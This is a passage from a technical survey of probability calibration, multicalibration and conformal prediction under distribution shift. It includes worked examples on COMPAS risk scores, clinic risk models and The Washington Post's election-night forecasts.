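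Narrow bins also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few predictions. If such a model makes ten predictions with 70% confidence, seven should be right, but six or eight often will be, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it's about 1 point. These gaps don't cancel across bins, because the formula ignores their sign. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that once bins are narrow enough to reveal the miscalibration, using four times as many halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

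The noise can reverse a comparison between models, because it is greater for models that are right about half the time than for models that are nearly always right. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of image models, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

Meteorologists already had a partial fix. For a bin with $m$ predictions of $p$ and an observed frequency of $o$, they replace the squared gap with

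$$(p-o)^2 - \frac{o(1-o)}{m-1}.$$

In the example with ten predictions, both terms average 0.021, so the apparent error disappears on average. Kumar and colleagues proved that with $B$ bins, the sample size needed for this estimate grows roughly with $\sqrt{B}$, rather than with $B$ as for the usual estimate.

The correction removes noise but can't detect errors that cancel out within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model. They fit a curve, as Platt did, and then replace its values within each bin with their average. The model then outputs only a limited number of probabilities, so its error can be measured. Its forecasts are coarser, but using many bins keeps the loss of detail small.

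### The probabilities below the top answer

Most of these tests check only the probability of the model's first choice. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The usual calibration error checks only whether first choices with 50% confidence are right half the time, so it can be zero even if 30% of such patients have the aggressive cancer.

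Checking each class separately would catch this, and it can change which correction looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling calibrated the top answer better, but vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, did better when each class was checked. Checking every class takes more data, especially for rare diseases.

### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's forecasts can cause a large change in the standard calibration error. Suppose half of a clinic's patients will certainly have a complication, the other half certainly won't, and the model gives everyone a 50% risk, which is perfectly calibrated. An update then gives 50.1% to the patients who will have the complication and 49.9% to those who won't. The new forecasts are slightly better, but the calibration error jumps from 0 to 49.9 points. With equal-width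 bins, the measured error after the update is about 50 points if the number of bins is even, because a boundary falls at 50%, and zero if it is odd.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use this kind of example to argue for a different target. They define a model's distance from calibration as

$$\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|p(x)-g(x)|,$$

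the average amount by which its probabilities would have to change to become those of some perfectly calibrated model. The updated clinic model is 0.1 points away, since it could go back to saying 50%.

Predictions and outcomes alone don't determine this distance. The nearest calibrated model might give different probabilities to patients who now share one, and whether it can do so depends on their features. Błasiok and colleagues therefore approximate the distance with the smooth calibration error,

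$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(p)\,(y-p)\bigr].$$

Like the weights of Gibbs and colleagues, $w$ detects where errors fall mostly in one direction. It must stay between −1 and 1, and its values at two forecasts can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves do. Without this second limit, the formula would give the ordinary calibration error. In the clinic, that error is 49.9 points, because $w$ could be −1 at 49.9% and +1 at 50.1%. With the limit, the two weights can differ by only 0.002, and the result is 0.05 points.

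A smooth error of $s$ guarantees only that the distance from calibration is at most $4\sqrt{2s}$, which can be much larger than $s$. For the clinic, this limit is 12.6 points. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can avoid a square-root gap of this kind. For people who want to keep using bins, they recommend adding the bin width to the measured error to get an upper limit on the distance. With 15 equal-width bins and a measured error of 2 points, the limit is 8.7 points, before any allowance for sampling noise.

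Błasiok and Nakkiran later developed a related measure, SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a weighted average in which nearby forecasts count most. This removes the jumps at bin boundaries, and SmoothECE uses the theory of distance from calibration to set how widely to average, so the user doesn't have to choose. Researchers now draw reliability diagrams in the same way, including for language models, as in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that SmoothECE plots leave out sharpness, roughly how much the forecasts distinguish between cases, which makes it hard to choose between corrections such as isotonic regression and simple binning.

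## Calibration within many overlapping groups since 2016

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and in 2016 a public dispute broke out over how it treats Black and white defendants.

### Two readings of one risk score

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk". Their counts give these percentages:

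| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low-risk score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups, since about 60% of higher-risk defendants of either race reoffended. ProPublica quotes the company calling the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". Under its later name, equivant, the company objected in *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters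 ignored the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by outside researchers, also attributed ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics.

One side had asked how often people with a given score reoffend, which matters to a judge who sees the score. The other had asked how likely people who will not reoffend are to get a high score anyway, which matters to those defendants.

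### Three conditions that conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can rarely satisfy both. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction $p$ of the people with score $p$ reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
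- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

A small case shows why. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. Let $x$ be the average score of people who won't reoffend and $y$ the average score of those who will. Balance means that $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who reoffend:

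$$50x + 50y = 50, \qquad 80x + 20y = 20.$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, both groups would give the same equation, and it would have many solutions, such as giving everyone the base rate as their score.

Now suppose the score is imperfect and takes only the values 10% and 60%. In group A, 80 people get 60% and 20 get 10%. In group B, 20 people get 60% and 80 get 10%. If, in each group, 60% of the people with the high score and 10% of those with the low score reoffend, the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But 32 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (64%) have the high score, compared with 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). COMPAS shows the same pattern with a smaller gap.

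Kleinberg and colleagues show that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. They don't say which condition to give up. Their theorem applies equally to scores that human experts assign.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defend calibration with a weather example. On each of ten days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly be better, since nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance. Yet they violate balance, because the sunny days in A had much higher forecast chances of rain than the sunny days in B. The researchers accept that some situations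 call for balance, such as deliberately correcting for historical discrimination.

### Calibration on every group in a class

Calibrating separately for a few large groups still allows discrimination against qualified members of those groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender who gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's true repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members can't get loans.

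Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration on every group in a large class at once. The class might contain every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define, such as "women under 40 with diabetes and high blood pressure", and the groups may overlap. For every group $S$ in the class and every predicted value $v$, the requirement is roughly

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in S,\; p(x) = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

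where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance such as 0.05. The people in one group who share one prediction form a cell, and the definition makes exceptions for cells too small to check. Multiaccuracy, the weaker condition behind the weight functions of Gibbs and colleagues, compares only the average prediction and average outcome of each whole group. Multicalibration is therefore a worst-case guarantee over the groups in the class and an average-case guarantee within each cell.

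Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves it:

1. Start with a prediction of 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a large enough cell in which the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance.
3. Add the difference to every prediction in that cell, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no such cell is left.

The algorithm can also start from an existing model, such as the clinic's, which gave all 1,000 patients a 20% risk when half had a 35% risk and half had 5%. If the high-risk half are the patients over 60, and "over 60" is in the class, their predictions are 15 points too low, so the algorithm raises them to 35%. The predictions still at 20% are 15 points too high, so it then lowers them to 5%.

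It isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The groups overlap, so raising the predictions for women may spoil those for diabetics, which had been fine. But every correction lowers the Brier score. If a cell contains a share $\beta$ of the population and its average outcome exceeds its average prediction by $\delta$, then adding $\delta$ to its predictions changes the expected Brier score by

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p-\delta)^2 - (y-p)^2\bigr] = \beta(\delta^2 - 2\delta\cdot\delta) = -\beta\delta^2.$$

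The same holds when $\delta$ is negative, and clipping predictions to between 0 and 1 cannot raise the score. In the clinic, each correction lowers the score by $0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.01125$, and together the two lower it from 0.16 to 0.1375. If the algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone, its initial score is 0.25. Since the score cannot fall below zero, the algorithm makes at most $0.25/(\beta\delta^2)$ corrections. If every corrected cell has at least 1% of the population and a gap of at least 5 percentage points, the limit is 10,000 corrections.

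### The price in data and search

The averages come from a sample, and the algorithm chooses which cells to check after seeing earlier results from the same sample. Reusing data like this invites overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit it with techniques from differential privacy, which keep any one person's record from having much effect on the answers. If every group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, a sample size on the order of

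$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\varepsilon^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

is enough. The number of groups matters little, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the logarithm. Precision is expensive, because halving the tolerance multiplies the sample size by about 45. Even for a tolerance of 10 points and groups of at least 10%, the denominator alone contributes a factor of 10 million. Later algorithms need less data in theory.

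The algorithm must also search the class, and its basic version checks the groups one by one. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 groups defined by exactly four of them. The search can be faster if the class has a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever membership in some group in the class is a clearly better rule than guessing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, which is believed to be intractable for many rich classes. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) therefore studies weaker versions of multicalibration that need less computation.

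In theory, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. The procedure can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is at most $6\varepsilon$ higher, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. This limit is small when the tolerance is very small, but a tolerance of 1 point allows an increase of 0.06, which is large compared with the clinic's Brier score of 0.16. More usefully, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if the procedure changes a model's predictions substantially, the change makes them more accurate.

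### One predictor for many decisions

Developers usually train a model to minimize one loss function, but its users may care about others. One doctor wants to give a cheap drug to everyone with a risk above 10%, and another wants to operate only above 30%. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines a single predictor that can serve them all. A predictor $f$ is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class of rules $\mathcal{C}$ if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family, there is a function $k$ such that

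$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, k(f(x)))\bigr] \le \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, c(x))\bigr] + \delta.$$

Here $k$ turns a predicted probability into an action, such as "treat above 10%", and $\delta$ is a small allowance. The doctor who uses $f$ this way does about as well as one who uses the best rule in the class for that decision, without retraining $f$.

Multicalibration provides this for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, such as squared error), as long as the class of groups is rich enough to describe the competing rules. Suppose a competing rule is to treat everyone over 60, and that group is in the class. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, those over 60 and the rest both have an average risk of about 20%, so there is no good reason to treat only the older ones. The doctor can do at least as well by choosing the best action for a 20% risk and applying it to all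 of them.

This route uses more data than necessary. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes earlier work showing that ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy can be enough. But good decisions on average don't imply fair treatment of groups. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be an omnipredictor even if it isn't accurate in expectation, meaning that its average prediction doesn't match the average outcome.

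### The counterpart for prediction sets

Prediction sets have an analogue called multivalid coverage. A conformal method that adapts to features gives each case its own threshold $\tau(x)$ for the nonconformity score. Multivalid coverage asks for

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G,\; \tau(X) = t\bigr) \approx 1-\alpha$$

for every group $G$ in the class and every threshold $t$ in use. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the condition on $t$ alone threshold-calibrated coverage.

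Coverage within groups allows a useless method that randomly outputs either every possible answer or none. Requiring the target coverage at each threshold rules this method out, because its coverage is 100% when it outputs every answer and 0% when it outputs none.

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives algorithms for two coverage guarantees. BatchGCP fits a threshold that varies with group membership and guarantees coverage within each group, even when groups overlap. BatchMVP aims for the full multivalid guarantee by correcting thresholds iteratively, much as the multicalibration algorithm corrects probabilities. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) points out that guarantees of this kind need the scores to be smoothly distributed, so the multivalid guarantee is not fully distribution-free. If a tenth of the patients in a cell have the same score, moving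 the threshold past that score changes coverage by 10 percentage points, and there may be no threshold that gives close to 90% coverage.

### Does the extra step help?

Some of the early applications were in medicine. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, describes how Barda and colleagues recalibrated two established risk scores, PCE for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They had more than a million patients for each score but still required at least 5,000 people per group. They tested the recalibrated scores on patients whose data the algorithm hadn't used, but all the patients came from the same health organisation, so the test doesn't show whether the corrections would work elsewhere.

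Other medical work has set finer targets. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a tolerance of 1 percentage point and checks every cell with more than 0.1% of the sample. Measuring a 50% rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,500 patients, so the whole dataset would need 2.5 million patients to reach that precision in a cell with 0.1% of the sample. With less data, meeting the tolerance mainly shows how closely the model fits the patients already in the dataset.

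Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether multicalibration improves on ordinary training. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on nine tabular, image and text datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and measured the calibration error of the worst group. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the gains were mostly negligible. The exception was a mortgage application dataset, where several kinds of model improved by 3 to 7 points.

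The Brier-score argument helps to explain the small gains. If the predictions in some cell were miscalibrated, shifting them would lower the loss, so a flexible model that has already minimized its loss has few such errors left. Models that were poorly calibrated to begin with had more room to improve. On a medical dataset, the original algorithm cut the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a crude classifier, from 28.7 to 10.4 points, but isotonic regression cut it to 12.2 without using any group information.

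The evidence for adding multicalibration was stronger with larger image and text models, but still mixed. For a network that classified Amazon reviews, multicalibration reduced the worst-group error from 9.4 points to 4.7, compared with 7.8 for isotonic regression, but lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a language model that detected toxic comments, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the error from 6.0 points to 4.3, while isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. Part of the loss of accuracy occurs because the examples set aside for multicalibration can't be used for training. Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings.

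*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes some of the practical difficulty to rounding predictions to a fixed list of values at every step. Meta's method, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), avoids this rounding. It trains a series of decision trees to correct a model and includes the model's own prediction among the features. A tree can then isolate a cell such as "over 60, with a prediction near 20%" without anyone having listed the group. The method repeats this with the corrected predictions and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. Users only have to name the relevant features, not the groups, which Tax and colleagues found many engineers struggled to define.

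Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. In an offline evaluation of 120 models, it lowered the overall calibration error of 86% of them, and the median reduction was 54%. But in a later batch of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

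Tax and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on how well isotonic regression works and on the trade-off between multicalibration and accuracy. On 11 public datasets, using the kind of named groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 54%, compared with 16% for isotonic regression. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured error. Tax and colleagues' measure reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, which grows with the amount of data, and their largest datasets had 3.2 million examples. A small error in a large group can therefore raise their measure a lot when the evidence for it is strong, even if it has little effect on Hansen and colleagues' measure.

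The production results are also weaker evidence for multicalibration than they seem, because they report overall performance and not calibration within groups. MCGrad adds new trees that use the original features, so some of the improvement may come from further training of the model, which Platt scaling can't provide. The source of the improvement hardly matters to a company that wants better predictions, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether small groups are better off.

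### Groups outside the class

Nearly every model is badly calibrated on some group. Hansen and colleagues note that one can collect the people for whom a model's prediction was wrong, and the model will be badly calibrated on them. Requiring calibration there would amount to requiring perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only on groups that one can identify in advance from the data, which excludes city A's sunny days. This restriction also excludes real groups that the features don't reveal. If a lender records only whether applicants belong to the poor community, predicting the community's average for every member satisfies multicalibration, and the creditworthy members are no better off than before.

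Multicalibration also does not correct bias in the outcomes themselves. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a multicalibrated prediction of arrest will reproduce the difference.

The guarantee still holds only on average within each cell. Suppose the clinic's 35% patients differ from its 5% patients only in a gene that nobody has tested for and that is unrelated to every recorded feature. Then predicting 20% for everyone is multicalibrated on any class of groups the clinic can define. As with coverage for every individual, the clinic could not detect the problem by collecting more records of the same kind.

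## Guarantees when new data differ from old, since 2019

Multicalibration provides guarantees for groups within one population, but the population can change. Suppose a blood-pressure model makes errors of 0 to 10 points for patients under 60 and 0 to 20 points for older ones, with all error sizes in each range equally likely. If 80% of a hospital's calibration patients are under 60, a threshold of 10 points covers all the younger patients and half of the older ones, or 90% overall. Then the hospital opens a geriatric ward and the proportions reverse. The same threshold now covers only 20% + 40% = 60% of patients.

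Statisticians call a distribution shift "covariate shift" when the mix of patients changes but outcomes for any given kind of patient stay the same.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, which is how common its features are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. In the hospital, younger patients get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and older ones 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is then the smallest score $s$ for which

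$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le s} w(X_i)}{\sum_{i} w(X_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $S_i$ is the score of calibration case $i$ and $x$ stands for the new patient's features. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

With 100 calibration patients, the 80 younger ones have a total weight of 20 and the 20 older ones a total of 80. A new older patient brings the total to 104, so the scores up to the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 93.6, which is 90% of the total. Reaching that weight takes all of the younger patients and 19 of the older ones, so the threshold is typically about 18 points. With unlimited data it would be 17.5, which covers every younger patient and 87.5% of the older ones, or 90% of the new population.

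The proof is the usual ranking argument with unequal probabilities. Suppose the records of all 101 patients are pooled without marking which one is new. Under exchangeability, each patient is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so an older patient is 16 times as likely to be the new one as a younger patient. The new patient's score is therefore at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 90%.

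The hospital has to know the weights, though only up to a constant factor. It also has to assume that patients with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes, which it can't check without outcomes from the new ward. If the ward's older patients are harder to predict than older patients in the earlier data, with errors of up to 30 points, the threshold of 17.5 covers only 67% of the new population.

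Estimating the weights requires the new patients' features but not their outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability $p$ of being new, the case's weight is $p/(1-p)$. Estimation is easier when two hospitals differ only in their proportions of men and women, because the weights then depend only on those proportions, however many other features the records contain.

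Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, which they resampled to create a known shift. At a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test favoured the method because the data had only five features and the true weights had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers used to estimate them.

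Bad estimates can reduce coverage. If the hospital estimates that older patients make up half of the new population when they actually make up 80%, its threshold is 16 points and covers 84%. Bad estimates can also make the intervals erratic. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of being new, which implies an infinite weight. Even after the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%, some of its intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

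Weighting reduces the effective sample size even when the weights are perfect. A common rule of thumb estimates that size as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 31 for the hospital's 100 patients. If only 2 of the 100 had been older, each older patient would need a weight of about 40. A new older patient would then have more than a quarter of the total weight, so the 90% interval would be infinitely long.

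### Adjusting after every prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method makes one prediction at a time and waits for the true answer before the next. At step $t$ it uses an error level $\alpha_t$ in place of the fixed $\alpha$, and then updates it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

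Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a success makes it slightly smaller. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer. If it rises above 1, the set is empty. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a bad week might begin like this:

| Day | $\alpha_t$ | Set aims to cover | Result | $\alpha_{t+1}$ |
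|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Success | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Success | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 93.5% | Miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | Miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | Every answer | Success | −0.020 |

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps,

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

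In the table, $\alpha_t$ fell by 0.125 over the first five days. Dividing that drop by $0.05 \times 5$ gives 0.5, which equals the gap between the 60% error rate on those days and the 10% target.

The numerator can't grow without limit. Once $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ must rise. Once it is above 1, the empty set must miss, so $\alpha_t$ must fall. No step is larger than $\gamma$, which keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Therefore

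$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The bound is that wide because it also covers error rates below the target. The same argument shows that the error rate can exceed the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, or 2.1 points.

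The derivation involves no probabilities, so it holds for any sequence of answers, including one from an opponent who sees each set before choosing the answer. Adaptive conformal inference needs no randomness because it can always output the set of all possible answers, whereas Foster and Vohra's forecaster needed randomness to stay calibrated even against a weaker opponent.

As with marginal coverage, a useless method can meet this guarantee, for example by repeatedly giving nine sets that contain every possible answer and then one empty set. Adaptive conformal inference comes close to doing this if $\gamma$ is very large. With $\gamma = 10$, a miss at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ leads to nine sets containing every answer, while a success leads to one empty set and then eight containing every answer. Yet the bound after 1,000 steps falls from 18 points to 0.11, so choosing $\gamma$ by the bound alone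 would favor this useless version.

The case for the method therefore rests partly on experiments. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed $\alpha$, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, around the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently at a 10% rate. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. The results still depended on the score, and coverage varied much more, even with the adaptive method, when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

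Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage at individual steps, under stronger assumptions. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes three of those assumptions as unrealistic, including that the user knows the size of the shift and never retrains the model. It replaces the result with one that adapts to the size of the shift. Both versions still need the true answers, and the 2021 paper does not resolve how to handle answers that arrive late or in large batches.

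### Bounding the loss

A hospital may have neither reliable weights nor prompt answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much coverage it could then lose. They also weight the calibration cases, but with weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The new case has weight 1. They prove that

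$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\; d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

$Z$ is the whole sequence of cases, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

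Cases with scores above the weighted threshold can hold at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. If swapping the new case with case $i$ does not change the distribution of the data, the new case is no more likely than case $i$ to have such a score. If it does, the distance between the distributions before and after the swap limits how much more likely a miss becomes. Under exchangeability every distance is zero, so weighting does not weaken the coverage guarantee if there is no shift.

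If the cases are independent and the population drifts so that a case from $k$ days ago differs from today's by a distance of at most $\varepsilon k$, weights of $\rho^k$ limit the loss of coverage to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, that is 2 percentage points. A smaller $\rho$ would shrink the bound, but at $\rho = 0.9$ the past cases have a total weight of less than 9, compared with 1 for the new case, so every 90% interval is infinitely long. After a sudden change $k$ days ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$, so with $\rho = 0.99$ the bound takes about 300 days to fall to 5 points.

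The bound is not very informative for large shifts. The hospital's old and new populations are 0.6 apart, which allows a loss of coverage of up to 84 points. Comparing only the distributions of the model's errors, as Barber and colleagues recommend, lowers that limit to 51 points, but the actual loss was 30. Fixed weights can't help in this case, because all the calibration patients come from the old mix. Barber and colleagues say that the result is meaningless if the distances are large, and that it is an open question how to tell from the data whether coverage will hold.

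The weights worked well when the data drifted gradually. The researchers predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 85.2% without weights and 89.0% with $\rho = 0.99$. When they also gave recent data more weight when fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were shorter than the unweighted ones. After they shuffled the data to make it exchangeable, all three versions covered about 90%.

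### Election night at The Washington Post

On election night in the United States, forecasters must use results from the counties that have reported to predict results in those that haven't. Small rural counties tend to report before large urban ones, and the east coast before the west, so the early counties don't represent the rest well.

The Washington Post ran its first live model in Virginia in 2019. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020), in *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*, describe how it predicted turnout in each precinct, with intervals that assumed normally distributed errors. The target was 95% coverage, but with three quarters of precincts reporting, coverage was 86% for the state's lower house and 81% for its senate. The reporting order may explain the shortfall, since turnout was probably unusually high in the urban precincts that reported late, but Bronner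 and colleagues also suspected that their intervals shrank too quickly as results came in.

For the 2020 presidential election, the Washington Post switched to conformalized quantile regression. Its published software, *elex-live-model*, compares current results with an earlier election and uses demographic features to predict the difference. Early counties aren't representative, so the modellers had to add an assumption, as Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* explains. They assumed that if a county that had finished counting had moved in some direction since 2016, similar counties would move the same way. This is much like assuming covariate shift, because the mix of counties may change during the night, but counties with the same features should behave alike.

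The team tested the model on every presidential election since 1992 and found that its predictions closely matched the results. On election night and for several days afterwards, while counting continued, it favoured Joe Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he won all three. Jeremy Bowers, the Post's director of engineering, said in Innovation Leader's *How the Washington Post created tools to cover elections in 2020* that it "totally worked". But correct predictions for three states in one election can't show whether the intervals had their stated coverage.

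Two replays of the 2020 election results show how much the reporting order can matter. Barber and colleagues calibrated on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of them using least squares and 78.2% using quantile regression. Giving more weight to demographically similar counties raised coverage to only 82% to 84%. Gibbs and Candès ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone. Coverage with a fixed $\alpha$ dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. However, they revealed each county's result before predicting the next, whereas a newsroom has to predict all the missing counties at once.

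Cherian, Bronner and Candès, in *Election modeling in 2024*, call the previous model unstable and describe a new one that combines two predictions for each county. One uses demographic features and the previous election, and the other extrapolates from the votes counted so far. The extrapolation needs a correction because late-counted ballots can lean towards one party, as in the "blue shift" towards Democrats that *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021) examines. The model learns this correction separately for each state.

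To build an interval for a whole state, the new model first predicts each county that has reported from the others and records the errors. It then uses the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to estimate the distribution of errors within groups of counties that have differed in the past. Finally, it simulates election night many times by resampling the errors and refitting the prediction rule, and takes a 90% interval from the simulated state results.

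This requires the errors that would remain after fitting the rule to the complete results to be independent across counties. In a state with 64 counties of equal size, independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points average out to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for the state. If all 64 counties share the same error, the state's standard deviation is still 3 points, and an interval that assumes independence is far too narrow. Cherian and colleagues wrote before the November 2024 vote. They illustrate their predictions with Florida's 2020 returns, but this illustration doesn't test the coverage of the new intervals.

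### Shifts chosen by an opponent

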